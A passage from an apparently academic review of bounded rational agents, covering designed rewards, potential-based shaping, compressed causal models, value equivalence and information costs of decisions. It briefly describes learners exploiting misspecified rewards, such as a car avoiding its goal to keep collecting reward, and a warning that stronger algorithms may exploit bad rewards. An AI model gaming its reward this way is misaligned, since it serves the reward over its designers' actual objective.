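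The reward tuned for the Dark Room scored 0.0782 in the Windy world unchanged, and the reward tuned for the Windy world did as well in the Dark Room as the one tuned there. Each reward could transfer because it contains nothing about rooms or fans and amounts to a rule that this kind of agent should avoid places where its model fails. However, the researchers had built both worlds to expose the limits they were studying, and both offered a safe detour. If the only way to the food led through the dark room, a strong penalty for entering it could starve the bird.

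A fifth experiment used a standard test in which a learner swings a two-jointed arm until its tip passes a certain height. Rewarding the height of the tip helped the learner at every level of detail in its representation except the coarsest.

### Rewards and estimates at the edge of the search

Designers can also help an agent that cannot plan to the end by adding an estimate of future value to the last state of each path it considers, as chess programs do. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, proves that this has the same effect as potential-based shaping, so an agent whose search is otherwise exact needs only the optimal value function, and no other reward can do better. Once the bird that could see the worm had learned an accurate model, a derived value for each state would therefore have served it at least as well as the recency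 reward.

When two paths begin and end in the same states, a general reward can penalize one of them for passing close to a pit, whereas an estimate at the edge adds the same amount to both.

A different reward is useful when errors arise inside the search. Some planners save time by sampling only a few possible results of each action. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and the planner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.55, so a planner that takes the maximum is too optimistic, and the error can build up at every level of the search. UCT, a popular method, makes good options look worse than they are because it averages over many simulated paths, and the early ones contain poor moves.

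Sorg and colleagues compared changing the agent's reward with adding value estimates at the edge of its search. They used small mazes with eight pits, where a fifth of all moves slipped, and the planner drew two samples for each action. General rewards, which the agent learned while acting, beat the estimates at every search depth and led to nearly optimal behaviour. The optimal value function helped more at depth 1 than at depth 3, because a deeper search contains more sampling errors that values at the edge can't remove. In a test with UCT, an estimate tuned to the planner's own errors did better than the true optimal values.

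The advantage depends on the size of the errors. In the board game Othello, Sorg found that general rewards beat potential-based ones when UCT searched 16 moves ahead but not when it searched 32. At the greater depth, poor simulated moves may have distorted the averages too much for either kind of reward to help.

In principle a reward can compensate for any fault in the model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, suppose that the agent should give action a in state s the score C(s, a), while its model gives the next state s′ a probability T(s′ | s, a). The reward

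R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max C(s′, a′)

subtracts in advance whatever planning with the model will add, so the agent ends up with the score C. If turning right should score 1, but a faulty model predicts that it leads to a state worth 5, then with γ = 0.9 the reward for turning right is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. A reward like this needs an entry for every state and action, and it contains the complete policy. Someone, or some learning process, must already have worked out what the agent should do. Sorg and colleagues gave a bird a model that left out the walls, and it took more than ten times as long to learn a good reward as a bird with an accurate model. The bird that ignored the faulty model learned fastest.

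### Which added rewards mislead a good learner

The birds' designers found good rewards largely by trial and error. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, later worked out which added rewards are safe for an ideal learner. They define the agent's state as its physical situation plus everything it has observed. An ideal learner then takes its own future learning into account when it plans, and explores only when what it might find out is worth the reward it gives up by exploring.

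If s is the physical state, h the history so far and h₀ the empty history at the start, the value of the agent's position splits into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀).

The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much better the agent can do from here because of what it has observed. The rest, which Lidayan and colleagues call the value of opportunity, is what this state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. For example, ruling out one wing of a maze has value of information even if the wing was empty, while standing next to a known source of food has value of opportunity.

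An added reward that tracks neither kind of value misleads the agent. To encourage exploration, designers often reward an agent for observations it failed to predict. Such an agent may sit forever in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it can't predict the next picture, even though the pictures are never useful. Rewarding accurate predictions can instead make an agent stare at a blank wall, because the wall is easy to predict.

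Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward is guaranteed to leave the best way of learning unchanged only if it is potential-based, with a potential that may depend on the whole history. The proof relies on the last potential, discounted back to the start, shrinking to zero. Without this condition, every added reward would qualify, because a history never repeats and one can always find potentials that produce a given series of rewards.

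One experiment tested this on a program that learns how to learn. The program produced agents that had ten pulls to divide between two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Without an added potential, the early agents switched levers too often. Adding a potential equal to the number of times an agent had pulled the first lever that paid out corrected this sooner, and the agents still ended up with the best strategy. When the same count was used directly as a reward, the agents kept pulling the first lever that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

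For an agent that learns a single task, Lidayan and colleagues prove a similar result for potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, and the agent can then gain almost nothing by trying to raise it. They tested this kind of potential on a car that has to back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. A reward for distance from the bottom taught the car to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the supply of rewards. An ordinary potential based on the current distance did no harm but did not help. With a potential based on the greatest distance so far, the car learned faster and still learned to reach the goal.

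These results concern agents that can eventually find the best behaviour. A limited agent may need a reward that fails the test. The recency reward fails because its total depends on how the bird moves, yet it helped the bird that could not see its food. Singh and colleagues argue that only a reward that permanently changes what is optimal could have done so, because the best plan for the original objective under the bird's faulty model was a bad one. Forbes and colleagues found similar evidence in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the methods that protected the optimal policy slowed learning.

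The case for giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's objective is strongest when the agent's limits are severe and lasting. Lidayan and colleagues warn that more powerful algorithms may be better at exploiting a badly chosen reward. If they are right, using a different reward becomes riskier and less beneficial as agents improve.

### The cost of finding the reward

The scores in the foraging table don't account for the computation needed to find the reward. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards in the experiment with boxes. Testing each one for a single life of 10,000 steps would take 540 million steps, while the agent that uses the chosen reward lives for only 10,000 or 20,000. Sorg acknowledges that the dissertation ignored the resources used by the search, as well as the memory and computing time that a complicated reward uses while the agent is running.

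The search also needs either the real environment or a simulator accurate enough to replace it. A simulator is a causal model, so this method still needs one. The designer runs the model many times in advance and stores the result as a few weights. This makes sense if the designer has far more computing power than the agent, or if many agents will use the same reward.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, tested whether a better reward is worth the resources an agent uses to find it. They call mitigation weak if a better reward exists, and strong if searching for one is the best use of the agent's limited resources. Their agent has one part that adjusts the reward to improve the designer's score and another that plans with the current reward. They compared it with an ordinary planner that used all its time to plan for the designer's objective.

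In a foraging grid of 15 squares, the agent that searched for a reward did better than an ordinary planner when each had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner could look further ahead and did better, acting optimally at depth 11. The scores covered all 20,000 steps, including the period when the reward was still poor. In a larger grid, where both agents planned with UCT, the reward-searching agent did better below about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agents also had to learn their causal model, it did better at every time limit tested, partly because the learned rewards encouraged exploration. But in a taxi task with a learned model, the agent that chose its rewards by Q-learning did poorly, possibly because the planner's behaviour kept changing as its model improved.

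These comparisons count computing time and experience but not the researchers' own contribution. In the foraging worlds, the researchers chose rewards for recency, closeness to food and errors in the agent's model because they knew the agent's limits. An agent that had to discover these features for itself would have faced a much larger search.

The Othello experiment is less open to this objection, because the reward was just a weighted count of pieces, with one weight for each square of the board. Learning the weights nearly doubled the time per decision for the largest planner, but the agent that learned its reward still scored higher than the ordinary one when both had equal time. But each trial took 30,000 games against the same fixed opponent, so some of the advantage may have come from learning that opponent's weaknesses.

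## The case for letting the utility function decide what the model contains

Sorg's simulated birds built their causal models without regard to what they wanted, and a specially designed reward then made up for the models' faults. A bounded agent could instead use its utility function to decide what the model contains, representing a distinction only if it could affect a choice the agent cares about. An animal that would eat dark and light berries alike doesn't need a model that separates them, and can use the memory to represent snakes instead.

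A simplified model can leave out too much. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the example of a driver overtaking a slower car. A model that contains only the slower car is simpler than one that contains every car on the road, but it could lead the driver to hit a car in the passing lane. The agent therefore needs some way to judge which details are worth keeping.

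### Measuring what a simpler model loses

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, compare detailed causal models with compressed ones. An agent can compress a model by merging several values of a variable, such as scarlet and the other shades of red, or by dropping a background condition, such as humidity. The same measure covers both. If C is a cause and E an effect, the information that the model gives about the effect is

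CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) × P(e | do(c)) × log₂( P(e | do(c)) / P(e) ),

where the sum runs over all values of the cause and the effect, and q(c) is the probability that someone sets the cause to c. This is Shannon information, computed with the do-operator. If Ĉ is the compressed version of the cause, compression loses CMI(C, E) − CMI(Ĉ, E) bits.

Some of that information may be useless to the agent, so Kinney and Lombrozo also calculate what it is worth. The value of observing O before choosing an action is

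VOI(O) = Σ P(o) × max EU(a | o) − max EU(a),

where each maximum is over the available actions. The value lost in compression is the difference between VOI for the detailed observation and VOI for the compressed one.

Suppose half the berries in a wood are dark and half are light, and the animal can see which kind a berry is before deciding whether to eat it.

| Berry | Survival if the animal eats | Survival if it leaves | Better choice |
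|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.84 | 0.75 | Eat |
| Light | 0.84 | 0.75 | Eat |
| Merged | 0.84 | 0.75 | Eat |

Merging the two kinds here loses no information and no value. In another wood the average is the same but the shades differ.

| Berry | Survival if the animal eats | Survival if it leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.98 | 0.75 | Eat |
| Light | 0.70 | 0.75 | Leave |
| Merged | 0.84 | 0.75 | Eat |

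For an animal that eats without noticing the shade, the uncertainty about survival is 0.634 bits. Knowing the shade lowers this to 0.141 bits for a dark berry but raises it to 0.881 for a light one. The average is 0.511, so merging the two shades loses 0.123 bits of information about survival. An animal that tells the shades apart eats only the dark berries and survives with probability (0.98 + 0.75)/2 = 0.865. With the merged model, it eats every berry and survives with probability 0.84, which is 0.025 lower.

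The same 0.123 bits would be worth nothing if leaving a berry gave the animal only a 0.65 chance of survival, because its best choice would then be to eat both kinds. A detail's value depends on the agent's alternatives and goals as well as on how the world works.

Kinney and Lombrozo propose that the tendency to compress rises with the resources needed to keep the detail and falls with the value of the information lost. If remembering shades uses resources equivalent to 0.01 in survival, the animal should remember them only in the second wood. Kinney and Lombrozo also prove that the two measures coincide for an agent whose only goal is to predict the effect and whose predictions are scored logarithmically. Such an agent has a reason to keep every informative detail its resources allow.

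### Experiments on causal claims

Kinney and Lombrozo tested the theory in six online experiments. In the first, 450 people read about experiments on an invented mushroom, rock or insect. In the insect version, 70% of larvae raised in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1% of those in cold tanks. The figure for warm, humid tanks was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant. People then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, such as the broad claim that a warm tank causes blue wings and the detailed claim that a warm, humid tank does.

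When humidity made no difference, participants rated the broad claim higher. At 85%, where ignoring humidity loses about 0.01 bits, the ratings did not differ significantly. At 98%, where it loses 0.06 bits, participants rated the detailed claim higher. The share who strictly preferred the broad claim fell from 36% to 21% to 10%. In a second experiment, 483 participants rated the broad claim before the detailed ones. Their preference for the broad claim fell from 39% to 2% as the loss rose from zero to 0.11 bits.

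A rival explanation is that people favour whichever cause makes the biggest difference to the chance of the effect. The third experiment, with 458 participants, included two cases in which compression lost no information. The size of this difference varied between the two cases, but people preferred the broad claim by about the same amount in both, as Kinney and Lombrozo's theory predicts.

The fourth experiment varied the decision. Its 372 participants read about headache medicines or training programmes. In the medicine version, one type of an invented ingredient called Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, and another type helped 70%. Some participants had to stock any medicine that helped at least half of patients, so both types qualified. For others the threshold was 80%, so only the better type did. With the lower threshold, participants rated the claim that Reptol relieves headaches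 about as highly as the claim that named the better type. With the higher threshold, they preferred the more specific claim, especially when the better type helped 98%. The researchers excluded 408 people, more than they kept, for failing comprehension checks, but the results were similar with everyone included.

These ratings could reflect the habit of leaving out what a listener doesn't need. So in the fifth experiment, 400 people wrote down what they themselves had learned, without the data in front of them. They distinguished between the types more often when the difference mattered to their decision, and otherwise more often wrote that both types worked. The amount of information lost had no significant effect.

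The final experiment involved no communication. In it, 202 people played a role-playing game in which they would later buy remedies, and chose between two note cards. One card cost 100 gold coins and showed only that mushrooms were stronger than flowers. The other ranked all five remedies and cost either 100 or 120 coins. Most people chose the full ranking when the prices were the same. When it cost more, people were more willing to pay for it if the remedies within each group differed a lot. Another version, with 182 people, confirmed the effect of price but found no significant effect of the value of the lost information.

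The experiments are good evidence that people fit the detail of their causal claims to the decision at hand, so a listener might be able to infer something about a speaker's values from that detail. They are weaker evidence that people also drop the detail from their causal models, because someone can leave a fact out of a summary and still remember it. The study that came closest to testing what people choose to store gave mixed results.

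### Merging causes by expected utility

An agent that learns from raw data needs a procedure for deciding what to merge. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues proposed causal feature learning, which merges two causes if they give every effect the same probability, and merges two effects if they are equally likely whatever the cause. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that this procedure can keep useless distinctions and discard vital ones. In their example, a person deciding whether to smoke faces the following chances of dying at each age.

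| Habit | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Does not smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

Merging by causal effect keeps the brands separate over differences of less than half a percentage point. It also combines dying before 50 with dying after 90, because they are equally likely in every row. But the person assigns a utility of about −1,000 to the early death and more than 2,000 to the late one.

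Kinney and Watson's alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, merges causes when this doesn't reduce the highest expected utility the agent can reach. All the causes that achieve that maximum form one group, and all the others form a second. The method merges effects only if the agent values them equally, whatever the cause. It therefore merges the two brands into "smoking" and keeps early and late deaths separate. The person loses nothing when the brands are merged, because not smoking is the best choice either way.

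The rule groups all inferior options together, however bad they are, which makes the result fragile. Suppose an animal survives with probability 0.84 if it eats a good berry, 0.75 if it eats nothing and 0.10 if it eats a poisonous berry. The rule merges eating nothing with eating a poisonous berry. This does no harm while good berries last, but once they run out, the animal cannot tell which of the two remaining options is better.

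A more conservative rule merges only causes with equal expected utility. Kinney and Watson use it for the first stage of learning, when the agent only observes. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, the algorithm merged two causes that each had an expected utility of 2.25. It kept two others separate, with expected utilities of 4.5 and 7.5, even though their effects were identical, because the agent's utility also depended on the cause itself. Merging by causal effect combined the second pair and kept the first pair separate.

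Kinney and Watson also reanalysed 13,140 weekly maps of winds and sea temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. Merging by causal effect had produced four wind patterns, including those behind El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the region's climate. When they gave the algorithm a strong preference for temperatures near 26°C, it identified only an extreme form of the wind that brings El Niño.

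Kinney and Watson consider the objection that this method reveals nothing about the climate and only reflects the interests of whoever supplied the utilities. They reply that discovery always serves some goal. This is a reasonable defence of a model that one agent uses for one purpose. It is less convincing for a climate model that fishermen, farmers and insurers have to share, because the single wind pattern would leave most of them without the distinctions they need.

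### Models that get the values right

Machine learning researchers have developed a similar idea for agents that plan over many steps. Such an agent often works by repeated updates. It starts with a rough value for each state, then replaces the value of a state s with

E[r + γ × v(s′)],

which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the agent uses its causal model only to compute these expectations. They call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if both models give the same update for every policy and value function in the set.

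A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about what will happen. Suppose a robot finishes a trip with a full battery half the time and an empty one otherwise, but its model always predicts a half-full battery. If a full battery is worth 10, a half-full one 5 and an empty one 0, the trip's expected value is 5 both in reality and under the model. The model is therefore value-equivalent for this value function, even though its prediction is never correct.

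This freedom helps when the agent can't store an accurate model. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the probabilities that make the observed transitions most likely. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the agent can represent only certain models, maximum likelihood may not select one that gets all the relevant values exactly right, even if one is available. Maximum likelihood spreads the model's limited capacity over every feature of the environment, including those that don't affect value.

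They compared the two methods on a maze of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each agent collected data by acting at random, fitted a model, planned with it, and tried the resulting policy in the real environment. The researchers also varied how complex the model could be. The models fitted for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and their advantage was especially large under the tightest limits on complexity.

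Grimm and colleagues think the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play games by planning with a model it had learned itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and the moves that its own search recommends. The survey treats a later variant of the principle, from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), as the closest match to this training method.

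Work from 2026 gives mixed support for the principle. *VPFlow* (2026) applies it to agents that learn from recorded data to reach many different goals. Its model may predict any of the states that the agent's value function rates alike for the current goal, so more predictions count as correct. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) tested a robot model that predicted only value. This version was the fastest, at 0.11 seconds per prediction, but it predicted value less accurately, apparently because it made too little use of what the model could predict about the future. A single number per situation may give a learner less to learn from than a full description of what happened next.

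In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), one part of the agent predicts the next observation for each possible action, and a separate part values the prediction. Training the predictor raised the agent's score from 61.7% to 66.4%. The trained predictor was exactly right for 99.7% of new observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed unfamiliar objects. Yet replacing its predictions with the true observations, while leaving the agent's list of available actions out of date, gave a score of 65.3%. The prediction errors therefore seem to have had little effect on the agent's score, even though nobody had trained the predictor to concentrate on value.

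Value equivalence also requires the agent to fit its model to the right value functions before it has learned what they are. Grimm and colleagues suggest using the values of many different policies, or whatever functions the agent can represent. Either choice makes the model less specialized than the basic idea implies.

### How people simplify a maze

People who plan a route also seem to leave things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person chooses which causes and effects to include by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the effort of thinking about them. They call a simplified model a construal. If c is a construal and π(c) is the best plan according to it, then

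value of c = U(π(c)) − |c|,

where |c| is the number of effects included. The utility U measures how well the plan works in the real situation. A plan to pull a coffee table across a room may look perfect in a model without the couch, but its utility counts the moment when the person trips over it.

In their mazes, a person loses one point for every step and one for every obstacle they keep in mind. Suppose that someone who remembers a certain wall can reach the goal in 10 steps, while someone who forgets it takes 14. Including the wall gives a value of −11 and leaving it out gives −14, so it is worth including. Including a wall that wouldn't change the route would only lower the value by 1, so it is better to leave that wall out.

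In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Value-guided construal predicted which obstacles they noticed. But people might just remember whatever lay near their path, so another experiment used mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. In one version, 78 participants had to say which of two positions an obstacle had occupied, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

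Two control groups showed that looking and moving couldn't fully account for this. One group of 88 people saw the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and another group of 80 followed a trail of markers along routes that earlier participants had taken. After Ho and colleagues took the controls' answers into account, the theory still helped predict what the planners remembered. It also predicted which hidden obstacles people chose to uncover with a mouse.

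The theory does not explain how people find a good construal. To calculate its predictions, Ho and colleagues made a plan for every possible subset of obstacles (128 plans for a maze with seven) and tested each plan against the full maze. They say this procedure is not meant to describe how people think. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) argue in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that calculating the exact value of a simplification requires a simulation with every detail included, so searching for the best simplification takes more work than using the full model from the start.

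One proposal is that people build the model while they plan. A person imagines moving along a promising path, looks just ahead, and adds an obstacle to the model only if the path is about to run into it. They may then forget obstacles they no longer need. In simulations on 40 random mazes, this method represented fewer objects on average than value-guided construal, and it gave the best balance of route length, memory and computation under most of the weightings tested.

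Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine earlier maze measures. In one memory experiment, the new theory and value-guided construal both fitted people's answers well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The new theory did much better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with a mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

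A further experiment tested the theories against each other. Participants predicted which of five buckets a falling ball would land in. Some obstacles deflected the ball without changing the bucket, so they were worthless according to value-guided construal. Others could change the bucket but lay on only about half of the ball's likely paths. People remembered the first kind better. Their memory had a correlation of 0.84 with the just-in-time theory's predictions and −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

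This result weakens the claim that people work out what matters before they start to plan. Their goals still shape the model, but less directly. In a maze, the goal suggests a path, and the path determines which obstacles the person notices. Factors unrelated to value also shape the model. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that people plan more easily with parts of a maze that lie close together, and simplify more easily when the relevant parts fall on one side of their field of view. Chen and colleagues add that people in a familiar town may already know which landmarks matter, so the older theory could describe experienced planners better than newcomers.

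### Serving more than one goal

The main objection to fitting a model to the agent's values is that the model may be useless for anything else. Suppose the robot with the faulty battery model takes on an errand that needs at least half a charge and is worth 10. The true expected value is 5, because the battery is empty half the time. The model predicts a half-full battery every time, so it values the errand at 10. The robot's earlier planning would not have revealed the mistake, because the model gave the right answer for every earlier goal.

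One reply is to fit the model to more goals. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink as the agent adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. Some additions don't shrink the set, because a model that gives the right updates for two value functions also does so for any weighted sum of them.

Their results also show roughly how much the other additions enlarge the model. In the earlier example of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the full model needs 1,900 probabilities. If the agent considers every action, a model that is right for ten independent value functions leaves at most 1,000 of these free. Twenty such functions leave none, so the agent needs the complete causal model, much as in the theorems about agents with many goals. Widening the set of goals therefore protects the agent but gives up some of the reduction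 in model size that made a specialized model attractive.

An agent can also give weight to possible future goals. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that people may value information with no present use because they are unsure of their own values or expect them to change. If an animal has a 10% chance of developing a need for which knowing a berry's shade is worth 0.2, remembering the shade is worth 0.02 to it now. However, the animal can only make this calculation for needs it can foresee.

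The other reply is to keep the detail and simplify it again for each task. Ho and colleagues' participants did this, since every maze had a new layout and needed a new construal. Kinney and Lombrozo similarly assume that people have a fragmentary picture of the world's causes and form a more definite model when they have to reason about something specific.

This works well for an agent short of planning time or working memory, because it has to think about only a few details at once. It does not help an agent that lacks the storage for a detailed model or the data to learn one. In the maze and ball experiments, the display contained all the detail, and in most of them people could look at any part of it while they planned. But an animal that never learned to tell dark berries from light ones cannot look up the difference when it starts to matter.

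## What each placement costs in memory and computation

The views so far rest on different assumptions about which store takes fewer resources. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a liking for carrots takes few and knowledge of vitamin A takes many. But for the robot with 102,000 possible goals, a causal model of 1,900 probabilities took up far less memory than a table of answers. Using stored knowledge also takes effort. One theory of that effort leaves out storage, but it shows that knowledge can also be held in a third place, the agent's habits.

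### A price for departing from habit

The theory measures effort by how far thinking changes what the agent would otherwise have done. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) bases this measure on physics. Processing information requires changing the state of a physical system, which takes work. In the paper's example, the system is a gas in a box, and the gas's volume represents the agent's remaining uncertainty. Each halving of the volume takes the same amount of work, so the total work grows with the logarithm of the reduction.

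*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* derives the same logarithm by modeling a decision as a search. The agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. If a fraction q of the options are in the set, this takes 1/q draws on average. Any measure of search effort that is continuous in q, falls as q rises, and adds up when the agent narrows its options in stages must be −log q multiplied by a positive constant. By this measure, finding one option in eight takes three times as much effort as finding one in two.

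Let p₀(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a out of habit, and p(a) the probability that it takes a after thinking. The agent chooses p to maximize

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × KL(p‖p₀), where KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / p₀(a)).

The first term is expected utility, where U(a) is the utility the agent expects from action a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero if the agent keeps to its habit and grows as the agent favours actions it would rarely take by habit. The number β determines how much utility the agent gives up for each nat. An agent with ample resources has a high β and gives up little, while an agent with β near zero can hardly depart from its habit.

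To find the best p, consider moving a little probability from one action to another. At the maximum, this makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to p(a),

U(a) − (1/β) × (ln(p(a) / p₀(a)) + 1),

must be the same for every action. It follows that ln(p(a) / p₀(a)) equals βU(a) plus a constant, and therefore

p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)).

Suppose two actions have utilities 1 and 0, the agent habitually takes each half the time, and β is 2. Then Z is 0.5 × 7.389 + 0.5 = 4.195, and the agent takes the better action with probability 3.695/4.195 = 0.881. Its expected utility is therefore also 0.881, which the divergence of 0.328 nats reduces by 0.164 to 0.717. Keeping to the habit would give 0.5. Taking the better action every time would give a utility of 1, but the divergence of 0.693 nats would reduce that to 0.653, so an agent with these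 resources does best to take the worse action about 12% of the time.

The agent can choose actions with these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an action from its habit and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U_max)), where U_max is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one with probability 0.135. It chooses the better action 88.1% of the time and needs 1.76 draws on average. The natural logarithm of 1.76 is 0.566, which equals the 0.328 nats plus β times the 0.119 in utility that the agent loses on average by sometimes choosing the worse action.

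The length of this search depends on the proportion of options that are good, not on the total number of options. In a simulation with a million options, the number of draws rose roughly in proportion to β, and each increase in effort brought a smaller gain in utility than the last.

### Knowledge stored as a habit

In this theory, one can move knowledge between the utility function and the habit. If we add any number g(a) to the utility U(a) of each action, we can compensate by multiplying p₀(a) by exp(−βg(a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The two changes cancel in the formula for p(a), so the agent's choices stay the same. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) similarly notes that varying the initial probabilities is equivalent to varying the initial utility.

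In the example, if g is −1 for the better action and 0 for the other, both actions have a utility of 0, and the agent's habit is to take the formerly better one with probability 0.881. The agent chooses exactly as before, but the information cost is zero because it only follows its habit. An animal might therefore eat a berry because its causal model predicts that doing so will help it survive longer, because it likes berries, or out of habit.

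The habit matches the utility function at only one level of resources. If β rises from 2 to 10, the agent with utilities of 1 and 0 takes the better action more than 99.99% of the time. The agent with the habit has equal utilities, so the extra resources don't change its behavior, and it still takes that action 88.1% of the time.

Overriding a habit also takes computation. Suppose 90% of the berries in a wood are red and good to eat, the rest are brown and harmful, and the animal always eats the red ones and leaves the brown. If its habit is to eat half the time, each decision uses 0.693 nats. If its habit is to eat 90% of the time, a red berry uses only 0.105 nats but a brown one uses 2.303, for an average of 0.325. No single habit does better, and this average is also the Shannon information that the animal's choices carry about colour. Two habits, one for each colour, would reduce the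 average to zero, but the animal would have to store both and recognize the colour before choosing between them. The theory doesn't count the memory or computation needed for those steps.

### What the price leaves out

This measure covers only the step from utilities to an action, so it leaves out the memory that holds the utilities and habits, the experience needed to acquire them, and the time needed to calculate an action's utility. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* assumes for simplicity that an agent can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps. The measure is therefore the same for an animal that calculates utilities of 0.84 and 0.75 from four probabilities as for one that looks up a stored liking of 0.09, because the two utilities differ by 0.09 and adding the same number to every utility doesn't change p. Most of the difference between a causal model and a liking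 lies in what the measure omits.

If an agent accounts for its limited resources by maximizing utility minus a penalty for computation, it faces a new optimization problem, typically harder than the first. Solving that problem also takes computation, which would need its own penalty, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* avoids this regress by assuming that the agent runs out of resources at an unpredictable point and acts on the best answer it has. Only an outside observer would describe the result as a trade-off between utility and computation.

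Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, uses the same kind of information limit to compare expected utility with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In active inference, an agent's preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes. When the agent can observe the full state of its environment, it picks the action whose predicted outcomes come closest to that distribution. Kuhn applies the limit to the outcomes of each action, not to the choice between actions. The solution turns utilities into a preferred distribution that gives more probability to outcomes with higher utility.

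If this distribution is the same for every action, the bounded expected-utility agent and the active-inference agent make the same choices in a fully observed environment. When part of the state is hidden, their objectives differ by a term that measures how unpredictable observations are given the state.

The match also requires the preferred distribution to reflect the agent's own utilities. In Kuhn's example, a paraglider can try for a 1 km mountain with a 0.6 chance of success or a 1.5 km mountain with a 0.4 chance, and ends up in a chasm if the attempt fails. An active-inference agent whose preferences rise in proportion to height is indifferent between the two, while an expected-utility agent that values extra height less and less prefers the safer mountain. The example compares only the agents' choices, so it cannot show which agent needs less computation.

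### Simple rules with complicated values

One way to compare the stores themselves is by the size of the representation each needs. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with logic circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth, a rough measure of running time, is the number of gates a signal must pass through in sequence. They construct environments in which a small, shallow circuit can represent the causal model, but no such circuit can represent the optimal value function (the derived value of each state).

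Their simplest environment amounts to a row of n lamps. At each step the agent picks two positions and flips the lamps there. It earns 1 for every step at which all the lamps are off.

1. To predict a lamp's next state, the model only has to check whether the agent picked its position. The lamp changes if exactly one of the two picks was that position. All the lamps can have their own small circuits working side by side, so the depth doesn't grow with n.
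2. To predict the reward, the model checks that every lamp is off, which takes a single AND gate after each signal has passed through a NOT gate.
3. Each move changes the number of lit lamps by two or leaves it the same. If the number is even, the agent can switch off all the lamps. If it is odd, at least one lamp will always stay lit.
4. The optimal value is therefore positive when the number of lit lamps is even and zero when it is odd. A circuit for the value function could also be used to tell odd from even.
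5. A classical theorem in computer science proves that no circuit of fixed depth can tell odd from even unless its number of gates grows faster than any power of n.

A two-layer circuit that lists every winning arrangement of 20 lamps needs 524,288 entries, while the model's rule is the same for any number of lamps. Zhu and colleagues prove similar results for a much broader class of environments.

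The value function in this example is large only if the agent has to compute it in a fixed number of layers. An agent with time to check the lamps one by one could track whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even with a single bit of memory, switching it at every lit lamp. The theorem therefore concerns the combination of memory and time, and gives no lower limit on memory alone.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, earlier found a similar gap when they measured size by the number of straight-line pieces, a measure that suits the networks used in machine learning. In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step the digits move one place to the left and the first one drops off. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1. For a small reduction in reward, it can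 also add 1 in the Hth place of the new number, where H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

The best policy is to accept the penalty whenever the digit about to move into that place is 0, because this turns a future 0 into a 1. That digit flips back and forth as the state goes from 0 to 1, so a graph of the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about 2.1 million for H = 20. The graph of the next state has at most three pieces for either action. Even an approximate policy made of straight pieces needs exponentially many pieces in H to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward.

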